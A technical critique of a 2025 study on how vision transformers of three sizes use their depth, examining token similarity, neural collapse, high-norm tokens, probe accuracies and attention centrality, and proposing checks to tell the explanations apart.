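This fits the raw profile well. The largest late increase occurs in the last block in all three of Krishna Kumar's models (0.107 in ViT-S, 0.224 in ViT-B and 0.098 in ViT-L). If the study took this last measurement after the final layer normalisation, the rescaling could account for part of the increase. A rise in similarity among tokens that the classifier ignores is weak evidence of how well the model uses its depth.

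This explanation does not fully account for the rise in the preceding blocks. Raw similarity in ViT-S and ViT-B is already rising at block 9, although later blocks still use the patch tokens. Ghiasi and colleagues also hid [CLS] from the patches until the last block, then inserted a constant value for it. The model still reached 78.61%, which shows that the last block alone can collect most of the necessary information. But in Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, a linear probe on [CLS] already reaches 81.28% after block 10, so [CLS] normally seems to collect most of that information before the last block.

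Raghu and colleagues trained classifiers on individual tokens and found that, in ViTs that classify from [CLS], single patch tokens did poorly even in the highest layers and remained tied to their locations. In a ViT that classifies from the average of its patch tokens, single tokens did almost as well as all tokens together. This suggests that how a model classifies affects how alike its patches become. It doesn't explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got good results from single patches in a [CLS] model, but differences between checkpoints might.

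The shared component could also come from the [CLS] token, if all patches copied from it. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) proves that patch tokens converge on [CLS] in a simplified network where [CLS] attends only to itself and every patch gives it a weight of at least ε. Each layer multiplies the gap between them, relative to the length of [CLS], by at most 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.5, at most 3% of the gap remains after 12 layers, but with ε = 0.1 the bound allows up to 54% (our calculations).

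Krishna Kumar's attention measurements make this an unlikely cause of the late rise in ViT-B. Krishna Kumar averages attention over heads and computes the share of time a random walk that follows the attention weights would spend on [CLS]. This share falls from 0.502 in block 0 to 0.004 in blocks 10 and 11, about what [CLS] would get if all 197 tokens received equal attention. At least one patch must therefore give [CLS] a weight of at most about 0.004, so the proposition guarantees convergence of only 0.2% per block (our calculation).

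### What neural collapse measures

Krishna Kumar interprets the Climb as neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 in classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their training images. It concerns the features that the classifier reads, with one vector per image, and has four parts:

- **NC1:** the features of all images in a class converge on the class mean, so the variance within classes vanishes relative to the variance between them.
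- **NC2:** after subtracting the global mean, the class means have equal lengths and are all separated by the same angle, the largest possible. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).
- **NC3:** the classifier's weight vectors align with the class means.
- **NC4:** the classifier's decisions match those of a simple rule that picks the nearest class mean.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) formally defines NC1 and NC2. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) formally defines NC1 and NC4 and extends both to earlier layers. For 1,000 classes, NC2 requires every pair of centred class means to have a cosine of −1/999. An average of −1/999 is not enough, because any 1,000 centred vectors of equal length have that average.

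Krishna Kumar reports NC1 and NC2 as distances from the ideal, so lower is better, while higher is better for NC3 and NC4. The study calls NC4 "decision margin" in one place and treats it as accuracy in another, neither of which is the usual definition. In a plot for ViT-B, all four measures improve over the final layers. The printed values for NC2 and NC4 allow a comparison with the similarity profile:

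| ViT-B | Block 8 | Block 10 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC2, distance from an ETF | 0.732 | 0.464 | 0.486 |
| NC4 | 0.608 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| Linear probe on [CLS] | 60.40% | 81.28% | 84.20% |
| Raw similarity | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.686 |
| Centred similarity | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

From block 8 to block 10, the arrangement of the classes improves a lot, but centred similarity doesn't change. Raw similarity rises over these blocks, but its largest late increase comes in block 11, where NC2 and NC4 stop improving. This last comparison is uncertain because the study also reports a second, very different pair of final-layer scores for ViT-B (NC2 of 1.679 and NC4 of 0.195).

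### Why neural collapse and token similarity are separate

The late rise would not be a sign of neural collapse even if the two coincided exactly. Neural collapse concerns similarity between different images of the same class, whereas the similarity profile compares patches within one image. The late rise and neural collapse can each occur without the other, as two invented models show.

In the first, every patch token is the sum of a class vector of length 1 and a patch-specific vector of length 3. The patch-specific vectors of each image add up to zero, so the mean of its tokens is the class vector. If the classifier takes this mean as input, all images of a class have identical features and NC1 is perfect, even though raw similarity is only about 0.1.

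In the second model, all patch tokens in an image equal the same random vector, which is drawn separately for each image regardless of its class. Raw similarity is 1, the highest possible value, but the features don't cluster by class.

Krishna Kumar's models are further from the theory than the first example because their classifiers use the [CLS] token rather than the patch tokens. The study doesn't specify whether it computed the four measures on [CLS] or on patch tokens.

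Work on other classifiers also gives little reason to expect a sudden collapse in the final layers. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) finds that variability within classes falls steadily through the shallower layers, then levels off in the deeper ones, while the arrangement of the class means keeps improving over the full depth. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proves that variability within classes decreases with depth in a simplified model.

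Transformers can reach neural collapse on easy tasks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that the NC1 score of a six-layer ViT trained on handwritten digits fell to about 0.02. ImageNet is much harder. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original 2020 experiments, the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier may therefore arrange its classes better from block to block without coming close to full collapse.

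### Telling the explanations apart

To find out what drives the raw curve, one can split the patch tokens' squared length into parts. Zhang and Papyan divide the variance of the final tokens into differences between classes, between images of the same class and between patches of the same image. Adding the squared length of the global mean, which all images share, gives the complete squared length:

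average squared length = global mean + between classes + between images of a class + between patches of an image

If tokens have similar lengths, raw similarity is roughly the share of the first three parts. The invented numbers below show three ways it could rise from 0.25 to 0.69.

| Part of the squared length | Before | Shared offset grows | Patches converge | Class component grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
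| Global mean | 5 | 147 | 5 | 5 |
| Between classes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 147 |
| Between images of a class | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Between patches of an image | 75 | 75 | 11 | 75 |
| Raw similarity | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Variance within classes ÷ between classes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |

Oversmoothing in the strict sense, where patches lose what distinguishes them, would shrink the variation between patches. A component that is the same for every image would enlarge only the global mean, and could come from the feed-forward step or even a constant offset. If the patches acquire class information, as the results of Ghiasi and colleagues suggest, the variation between classes should grow. Only this last case would also lower the NC1 ratio, computed here on image means. Real models may well combine all three.

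In Zhang and Papyan's standard ViT-B, image means at the last layer differ much more within classes than between them, which is far from neural collapse. But raw similarity stays low in that model, so we can't infer from this result what happens in a model where similarity rises. Nobody seems to have published the full block-by-block split for a model with a clear late rise.

Computing the decomposition requires little more than the stored tokens, and labels are needed only to separate the variance between classes from the variance within them. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images include 50 per class, which is enough, although the estimated variance between classes will be too high by about a fiftieth of the variance within them. Measuring the parts before and after each attention and feed-forward step would show which step produces the change. If attention causes the rise by averaging,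 the part between patches should shrink relative to the others at the attention steps. If the feed-forward network adds a common vector, the global mean should grow at the feed-forward steps.

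## Checking for high-norm tokens

A few very long patch tokens can raise centred similarity even if the other patches do not become more alike, as the example with four long tokens showed. Many vision transformers have such high-norm tokens, so anyone interpreting a rise in the centred curve should first check for them at the blocks where it rises.

### How they came to light

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of high-norm tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They wanted to know why the object-discovery algorithm LOST worked well with DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. At the output of the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most token norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. The norms of these tokens were roughly ten times those of the others and formed a separate peak in the histogram. A base-sized DINO had no such tokens.

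The high-norm tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15, and they appeared only after about a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They tended to occur at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as plain background.

To find out what the long tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| Probe | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
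|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but held far more about the whole image, at least on the two fine-grained tasks. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models store global information in redundant patches.

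They then gave the models somewhere else to store it, by adding four register tokens to the input during training. They did this for DeiT-III, which learns from labels, OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2. The long patch tokens disappeared in all three. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but the LOST score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III. (It fell slightly for OpenCLIP.)

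### A handful of neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the part of the network that gives these tokens their high norms. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through a base-sized OpenCLIP with 12 blocks and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and feed-forward step. This maximum jumped after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and [CLS] began to attend strongly to the high-norm tokens only after that. Fewer than ten feed-forward neurons (hidden units) had consistently high activations on these tokens.

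Jiang and colleagues confirmed that these neurons matter by moving their activations. They copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, which made the chosen patch the long one. They could also move the activations to an extra token outside the image, which they call a test-time register. This removed the long tokens from the patches without retraining, and the model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images from class names stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered that accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs a long token somewhere.

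If high-norm tokens raise centred similarity, the step that triggers the rise does not average across patches, although earlier attention steps may influence which patches activate the neurons.

### Which models have them

Model size alone does not predict high-norm tokens, although Darcet and colleagues linked the two in DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* plots output norms for 5,000 ImageNet images and finds high-norm tokens in small and base-sized models too. The base-sized OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The pattern was less distinct in the small DeiT-III, where most norms were between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to 1,400 but no separate peak. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had no clear outliers.

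High-norm tokens also don't take the same form in every large model. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied single entries of a token that are far larger than all others. They found such entries in a few patch tokens of the large CLIP and DINOv2 models, but not in a large masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. In the MAE, one entry was large in every token, which would raise raw similarity, but centring would remove most of that increase.

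One has to check the token norms after every block, because a plot of the output norms alone can miss extreme entries that are gone by the output. In DINOv2-Large, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found that some patches drew strong attention from [CLS] without having high norms at the output. Sun and colleagues found that the extreme entries in this model appear in the later blocks but disappear after the last one.

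### Stored information or a constant

Unlike Darcet and colleagues, Sun and colleagues consider the extreme entries a constant that attention needs, because the entries have nearly the same values in every image. Setting the two largest to their average values barely changed the accuracy of the large CLIP model, while setting them to zero lowered it a lot. Sun and colleagues also replaced all the registers of DINOv2 models, at every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images, which changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

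The two accounts are compatible. The high-norm tokens must carry some information about the image, because a classifier could not distinguish aircraft models from a constant vector. But the model may not depend on that information for classification, and the few entries that give the tokens their high norms can still be constant.

The constant part matters more for the similarity profile. If the same few entries dominate every high-norm token, these tokens point in nearly the same direction, so their effects on the image mean add up instead of cancelling.

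High-norm tokens may also raise raw similarity by adding a shared vector to every patch. Sun and colleagues found that, in a language model, tokens attending to the extreme ones all received nearly the same update from them. If the same happens in vision transformers, dropping the high-norm tokens before computing the profile would not remove the effect, because the other patches have already received the update.

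### A precedent from comparing layers

Outliers have misled researchers about depth before, in comparisons between layers. Large convolutional networks often contain long runs of layers that look almost identical under CKA, which suggests that many of the layers are redundant. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces these runs to a small number of images with very large activations.

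Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly each test image contributed to the main direction of variation in a 164-layer ResNet. Most images contributed little, but some contributed orders of magnitude more than the median, and these shared simple features such as a blue background. When they left out the 10% of images with the largest contributions, the blocks of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

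The images responsible for the blocks also varied between runs. One network responded most strongly to blue backgrounds, and another with the same architecture responded most strongly to white ones. Nguyen and colleagues could also train networks that lacked the blocks without harming generalisation.

These outliers were whole images in ResNets, not tokens, and the usual linear form of CKA gives more weight to longer vectors. Centred similarity instead gives every token the same weight after subtracting the mean, so a long token affects it mostly through the mean. In both cases, the remedy is to leave out the outliers and repeat the measurement.

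### The models in the 2025 study

High-norm tokens could explain some of the centred curves in the 2025 study, but nobody seems to have tested this. Krishna Kumar reports token norms only at the input, and we know of no published norms by layer for ordinary supervised ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L models of this kind.

Related models provide indirect evidence. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists a ViT trained with labels among the models that have high-norm tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) inspects the norms in three sizes of DeiT-III and then sets the cutoff for high-norm tokens at 500 in layer 10 of the small model, 500 in layer 9 of the base model and 1,000 in layer 18 of the large one. But DeiT-III has its own training recipe, so the models in the 2025 study may behave differently.

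High-norm tokens could explain when centred similarity changes. In ViT-S, it jumps at block 6 and then declines almost to zero, as it would if high-norm tokens appeared mid-network and later shrank. In ViT-L, it starts to climb around block 12, and Sun and colleagues first saw extreme entries at layer 13 of a CLIP model with the same number of blocks.

The size of the rise is harder to explain. In the earlier example, four tokens ten times as long as the rest gave a centred similarity of 0.026, far below the values in ViT-L's late layers. Eight such tokens would give 0.10, and nine would give 0.12 (our calculations). Unless something else contributes, ViT-L would therefore need about twice as many long tokens as Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, or tokens about twice as long.

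Krishna Kumar's attention measurements don't settle the matter. From block 20 onwards, the index of how quickly attention spreads information in ViT-L is at least 0.939 out of 1. The index approaches 1 when all tokens distribute their attention in the same way, whether they attend to the same few patches or equally to all tokens. The largest long-run shares of attention among the patches would help distinguish these two cases. The calculation behind the index gives every patch's share, but Krishna Kumar reports only [CLS]'s.

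### The check

The check needs only the stored patch tokens, apart from the last step.

1. **Plot the norms.** Compute the norm of every patch token after every block, before any layer normalisation. Plot the median, the 98th percentile and the maximum against depth, and draw a histogram for the blocks where centred similarity rises.
2. **Drop the long tokens.** If the histogram has a separate peak, drop the tokens in it. Otherwise, drop the longest 2% in each image, which is four out of 196.
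3. **Recompute the image mean and the curve.** Use only the remaining tokens for both. Dropping the long tokens only after centring would leave their effect on the mean in all the others.
4. **Vary the cut.** Repeat the calculation with 1%, 5% and 10%, and with the same numbers of randomly chosen tokens as a control.
5. **Compare the mean with the median.** Compute the median of the centred cosines over all pairs of the original tokens.
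6. **Repeat with registers.** Measure a comparable model that has registers, or add a test-time register to the same model.

The 2% cut is a convention and can easily remove too few tokens or too many. If an image has eight tokens that are ten times as long as the rest, dropping four of them still leaves a centred similarity of 0.027 (our calculation). If an image has no such tokens, the cut removes ordinary ones.

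*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem. It selects the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 and concludes that high-norm tokens mainly represent texture and background. But Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in this model, and neither did the two later studies of it. The selected tokens may be ordinary tokens with relatively large norms, so this result is weak evidence about the outliers that Darcet and colleagues described.

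### Reading the results

One might expect the median to ignore a few long tokens, since they take part in only 4% of the pairs. It doesn't, because the shifted mean affects every pair. Three invented images show how the measures behave:

| Image (our calculations) | Mean cosine | Median cosine | Mean after dropping four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens 20 times as long as the other 192, sharing a direction | 0.118 | 0.139 | −0.005 |
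| 70 very short tokens sharing a direction, 126 long ones all perpendicular | 0.109 | −0.007 | 0.113 |
| Bird covering a quarter of the patches | 0.246 | 1 | 0.278 |

In the second image, the short tokens are a hundredth as long as the others and might represent a plain background. They nearly coincide, so they all lie on the same side of the image mean. Only an eighth of the pairs are highly similar, which raises the mean similarity but not the median. A raised mean similarity with a median near zero suggests that the similarity comes from a minority of pairs. If both are raised, most pairs have become more similar, and we can tell whether the long tokens are the cause only by dropping them.

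In the bird image, all tokens have the same length before centring, so the last column shows the similarity if the four dropped tokens are bird patches. The similarity goes up because the two groups become even more unequal in size.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No unusually long tokens where the centred curve rises | High-norm tokens are not the cause. Short background tokens or groups of patches are better candidates. |
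| Long tokens appear where the curve rises, and dropping them returns it to the floor | A few tokens caused the rise. It is not evidence that the other patches have converged. |
| Dropping them removes part of the rise | The cut missed some long tokens, or there is a second cause. A larger cut can help to tell which. |
| Dropping them changes little or raises the curve | The rise comes from the remaining patches. |
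| Random removal has the same effect | The result does not depend on the long tokens. |

A small object could produce the second result if its patches have the tokens with the largest norms. The method that Ro and colleagues use to study attention helps rule this out. They enlarge an image slightly and take two crops offset by one patch in each direction, so that most patches appear in both with the same pixels. In the base-sized DeiT-III, attention from [CLS] to ordinary patches moved by an average of 0.38 patch widths between the crops, while attention to high-norm tokens moved by 5.97. A real object's tokens should stay on the object in both crops, whereas high-norm tokens often jump to another part of the image.

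Another useful check is to compare images within one model. If high-norm tokens cause the rise, images without them should have a centred similarity near the floor at the same block. This comparison requires no further runs of the model, but images without high-norm tokens may also differ in other ways, such as having less plain background.

Raw similarity should hardly change when the high-norm tokens are dropped. Four tokens are in only 774 of the 19,110 pairs, so even if all these pairs had a cosine of 1, they would add only about 0.03 to a raw similarity of 0.25 (our calculation). The high-norm tokens therefore cannot directly account for the large late rise in the raw curves, though they could still contribute through the shared update described above.

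### What registers add

Dropping high-norm tokens changes only the measurement, whereas adding registers changes the model's computation. If the rise in centred similarity disappears in both cases, the evidence that high-norm tokens cause it is much stronger. If the rise persists after registers have evened out the patch norms, most of it must have another cause.

DINOv2 is the easiest model to start with, because its developers released small, base, large and giant versions both with and without registers. The large and giant versions are the most useful, since the smaller ones have no clear outliers to remove. At 224 pixels, DINOv2's 14-pixel patches give 256 tokens per image and a similarity floor of about −0.004. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches also emerged in a model with 7 billion parameters and that registers eliminated them.

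The released models with and without registers come from separate training runs, so their curves may differ for reasons other than the registers. A test-time register avoids this problem because the weights stay the same. It is also more practical for the models in the 2025 study, which have no published counterparts with registers. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the method on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, so one would first have to check that a supervised classifier has similar neurons and keeps its accuracy after the change.

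Even a successful register test does not show how much the patches have in common. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to [CLS] lay inside the labelled object's bounding box. In their supervised ViT, this happened in 42.7% of images, and adding registers, which removed the high-norm tokens, changed the figure only to 41.5%. For a ResNet, it was 68.4%. Information about the whole image can therefore remain in background patches with ordinary norms, and raw similarity may well still rise in late layers after every high-norm token is removed.

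## Comparing small, base and large models

The claim that ViT-L wastes depth comes from comparing its curves with those of ViT-S and ViT-B. Krishna Kumar compares the length of the flat middle, how fast the models gain information about the class and lose information about the input patches, and the role of the [CLS] token in attention. Most of these comparisons match the models by block number, although ViT-L has twice as many blocks as the other two.

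### How long the flat middle lasts

The flat middle is 6 blocks long in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L. Depth can't explain the difference between ViT-S and ViT-B, which both have 12 blocks, although Krishna Kumar attributes the different lengths to depth.

The lengths also depend on the unstated threshold below which a block counts as flat. Only values above 0.040 and up to 0.055 reproduce all three lengths, and other thresholds give quite different results (our counts from the study's printed values):

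| Threshold | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.07 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

A threshold of 0.05 is high for a measure whose minimum is −0.005. It classifies all of ViT-B as flat because the model's centred similarity is at most 0.014 after every block. With a threshold of 0.01, the flat middle takes up exactly half of each model, and it is longer in ViT-L only because that model is deeper.

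We shouldn't rely much on that regularity either, since it disappears at 0.02. The length of a run depends on both when the curve starts to climb and how high it later climbs, so it is a poor way to compare curves with different peaks. A safer measure is the block at which centred similarity becomes positive and stays positive. This is block 5 in ViT-S and ViT-B and block 11 in ViT-L, the last block of the first half in all three models.

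Jeddi and colleagues had plotted token similarity against relative depth several months earlier, for several sizes of ViT and three training methods. Similarity was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end, and this pattern was much more consistent across models than their attention measures. They computed similarity from uncentred attention keys, so their curves are closer to a raw profile than to the centred one.

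### Class information and patch information

The argument about wasted depth relies more on two other curves. For class information, Krishna Kumar uses the linear probe on the [CLS] token. (The accuracies are all multiples of 0.02%, which fits a test set of 5,000 images, a tenth of the ImageNet validation set.) For patch information, the study uses the linear decoders that reconstruct each patch's original embedding from its own token, and scores them by

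InfoX = 1 − (E − E_perfect)/(E_zeros − E_perfect)

where E is the decoder's mean squared error, E_perfect is the error of a perfect decoder and E_zeros is the error of always predicting zeros. The table gives both curves at equal fractions of depth, so the row for one half compares ViT-B after 6 blocks with ViT-L after 12.

| Blocks completed | Probe, S | Probe, B | Probe, L | InfoX, S | InfoX, B | InfoX, L |
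|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 18.7% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.661 |
| One half | 29.0% | 32.9% | 39.8% | 0.105 | 0.182 | 0.392 |
| Three quarters | 45.9% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.216 |
| Eleven twelfths | 71.3% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.158 |
| All | 78.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.143 |

In all three models, every block raises probe accuracy and lowers InfoX. ViT-L keeps far more patch information than ViT-B at every stage, even at equal fractions of depth. This is not necessarily a fault, because probe accuracy is measured on the [CLS] token and InfoX on the patch tokens. The patch tokens can retain details of their patches while the [CLS] token collects the information used for classification.

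The InfoX scores are also hard to compare across sizes because each decoder has a different target. Each model learns its own way of turning patches into tokens, and ViT-S tokens have only 384 numbers. Reconstructing pixels instead would give all three models the same target. ViT-B and ViT-S have the same number of blocks, but ViT-B scores about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high at the fractions in the table, so depth is not the only influence on the score.

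Krishna Kumar's summary of the probe results wrongly shows ViT-L gaining the least accuracy across its layers. It lists gains "from the first to the last layer" of 32.2 points for ViT-S, 34.1 for ViT-B and 29.5 for ViT-L. The study's full tables give gains of 75.8, 81.9 and 83.4 points from the first to the last block, so ViT-L gains the most. The smaller figures match the gains between blocks 7 and 10 in ViT-S, 6 and 9 in ViT-B, and 17 and 21 in ViT-L. These ranges cover the steepest part of each curve, and the range for ViT-L is one block longer than the other two.

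### The Information Scrambling Index

To measure how far information about a patch has spread to other tokens, Krishna Kumar trained a second decoder that can use all patch tokens of the image. If t_p is the token of patch p at some block, the two decoders predict

own token only: F t_p

all tokens: sum over q of M_pq F t_q

F is a learned square matrix as wide as the token, and M is a learned 196 × 196 table of weights that is the same for every image. The Information Scrambling Index is the difference between their scores:

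Scrambling Index = InfoX(all tokens) − InfoX(own token)

Krishna Kumar interprets a small positive index as productive communication between patches, a value near or below zero as too little useful communication, and a large value as excessive mixing. Krishna Kumar therefore describes ViT-S as collapsing, ViT-B as controlled and ViT-L as chaotic.

| Model | Block 0 | Lowest value | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
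| ViT-S | 0.020 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| ViT-B | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.031 |

The curves of ViT-B and ViT-L both fall from block 0, reach a minimum before or around the middle, and then rise. Krishna Kumar describes the index of ViT-L as rising monotonically, but it does so only from block 11 onwards. Krishna Kumar's stable range of 0.004 to 0.009 for ViT-B leaves out the first two blocks. At block 0, ViT-B has an index of 0.026, close to the level that supposedly marks excessive mixing in ViT-L.

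The high values at block 0 also raise doubts about what the index measures, because it can be positive without any mixing between tokens. Neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike, so if a token has lost some detail of its own patch, its neighbours can help to fill it in, even if the model has never exchanged information between them.

Negative index values, such as −0.001, reflect imperfect training or overfitting. The decoder that uses all tokens can always imitate the other one by giving each token a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest, so with ideal training and unlimited data it can't do worse. A negative value is therefore not evidence that mixing has damaged the tokens, as Krishna Kumar suggests.

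The index after the last block is much higher in ViT-L (0.031) than in ViT-B (0.009), but ViT-L also has more patch information left to recover. As a share of the own-token score, the index is 22% in ViT-L and 17% in ViT-B (our calculation), a much smaller difference. ViT-L also gains most of its class information while the index rises. Between blocks 12 and 23, the index goes from 0.007 to 0.031, and probe accuracy goes from 42.5% to 85.5%. These two curves give no evidence that the mixing is unproductive.

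### The [CLS] token in the attention graph

The last piece of evidence is the centrality of [CLS], the share of time a random walk following the attention weights spends on that token. Equal attention to all tokens would give a centrality of about 0.005.

Centrality falls from 0.458 to 0.018 in ViT-S, from 0.502 to 0.004 in ViT-B and from 0.373 to 0.010 in ViT-L. Krishna Kumar concludes that good models learn to bypass the [CLS] token and instead reach a consensus among the patches, and that ViT-L takes almost twice as many blocks as ViT-B to do so. ViT-B first reaches 0.005 after 10 of its 12 blocks (83%) and ViT-L after 17 of its 24 (71%), so ViT-L gets there earlier as a fraction of its depth.

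The walk moves from each token to the tokens it attends to, so the centrality of [CLS] depends on how much attention it receives, not on how much information it collects. Low centrality therefore doesn't mean that a model bypasses [CLS]. If every token, including [CLS], attended equally to all patches and none attended to [CLS], then [CLS] would gather information from the whole image but have a centrality of 0.

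The probe results fit this case well. In ViT-B, accuracy on [CLS] rises from 60% to 84% over blocks 8 to 11, where its centrality is at most 0.007. Raghu and colleagues found a related pattern in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet: in the first half of the model, skip connections mostly preserved the [CLS] token while the blocks made large changes to the patch tokens, and in the second half the reverse happened. Both results suggest that late blocks change [CLS] substantially, even if the patch tokens no longer receive much information from it.

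Krishna Kumar also points to an instability in ViT-L, where centrality jumps from 0.004 to 0.049 at block 20 and then drops back to 0.010. Centred similarity also jumps at block 20, from 0.060 to 0.105, so the change is abrupt on both measures. But probe accuracy rises by 9.0 points in that block, more than in any other, so the probe results give no reason to regard the change as a malfunction.

The study cites a rank correlation of about 0.89 between centrality and NC2, the score for how evenly the class means are arranged, to link low centrality to good class geometry. A rank correlation over three untied pairs can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so this one must include measurements beyond one per model, perhaps from single blocks. Two quantities that both change steadily with depth will correlate across blocks whether or not one affects the other.

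### The ten extra blocks

Krishna Kumar estimates that ViT-L needs about ten more blocks than ViT-B to reach a comparable balance of class and patch information. At block 8, ViT-B has a probe accuracy of 60.4% and an InfoX of 0.104. ViT-L reaches a similar accuracy, 59.3%, at block 18, but its InfoX is then 0.200 and never falls to 0.104, so the two models match only in class information. Krishna Kumar describes the delay as 125% more depth, calculated from the block numbers 8 and 18. Because numbering starts at 0, ViT-B has used 9 blocks and ViT-L 19, which is 111% more.

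A model with twice as many blocks that did the same work in steps half as large would need 18 blocks to get where ViT-B gets in 9. Nine of the ten extra blocks are thus what one would expect from doubling the depth. The same holds if we choose other points on ViT-B's curve and count how many blocks ViT-L needs to reach at least the same accuracy (our counts):

| Probe accuracy | Blocks used by ViT-B | Blocks used by ViT-L | Difference | Ratio |
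|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 32.9% | 6 | 11 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 48.9% | 8 | 17 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 60.4% | 9 | 20 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 72.4% | 10 | 21 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 81.3% | 11 | 22 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 84.2% | 12 | 23 | 11 | 1.9 |

The difference grows from 2 blocks to 11, but the ratio stays close to 2. ViT-S also lags behind ViT-B by this method, needing 11 blocks to pass 60.4%, even though the two models are equally deep. A lag in blocks can therefore have causes other than excess depth.

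Stretching doesn't fully explain the difference between ViT-L and ViT-B. ViT-L is 7 points ahead at half depth and 8 points behind at three quarters. In between, its accuracy rises only from 45.2% to 49.7% between blocks 13 and 16. This part of the curve best supports the idea of unproductive layers. But InfoX falls from 0.315 to 0.235 over the same blocks, so the patch tokens continue to change, and a probe on [CLS] can't show whether those changes prepare the fast rise that follows.

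Independent evidence supports relative depth as the better way to line up ViTs of different sizes. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models images of stripes at many angles and measured how closely the similarities between a block's responses followed the differences in angle. In four families, including DINOv2 and DeiT III, the curves for all sizes overlapped almost exactly when plotted against relative depth.

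The exception was AIMv2, which has 24 blocks at every size and grows only in width. Mohan and colleagues infer that adding depth preserves what a model encodes at each relative depth and that adding width changes it. The inference about width is doubtful, because the small and base versions of DeiT III also have the same depth but different widths, yet their curves overlap.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested for stretching more directly. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper, separately trained Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps predicted the 14B model's activations best when the two layers were at the same relative depth. One could run the same test on ViT-B and ViT-L, since both represent an image by the same 196 patches.

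This result can also support the case against depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of computing something new, which they consider inefficient. Equal progress at equal fractions of depth could therefore mean that ViT-L uses its additional blocks to do the same work more precisely, or that it uses 24 blocks for something that 12 can do nearly as well. The comparison does rule out a specific set of ten idle blocks.

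One pitfall of comparing models by relative depth is uneven resolution. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares models of 12 to 40 layers at nine relative depths, and its last two points are one layer apart in the 12-layer models but three apart in the 24-layer ones. A change over the last few layers can therefore look sudden in one model and gradual in another. Every block of a 12-block model has an exact counterpart in a 24-block model, but the deeper model also has a block between each pair of neighboring counterparts.

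Another pitfall is to divide a score by the number of layers and interpret the result as efficiency. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, estimate how many distinguishable states a language model passes through, using the similarity between its layers. They prove that if all L layers add updates of the same size that are completely unrelated to one another, the score is only

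2L/(L + 1)

because each state still contains everything that earlier layers added. This gives 1.85 for 12 layers and 1.92 for 24. Divided by depth, the scores are 0.15 and 0.08 (our calculations), so the deeper model appears to use its layers half as well, even though every layer adds something new. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored lower still. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of that gap to correlated updates and warn against treating it as evidence of unused depth.

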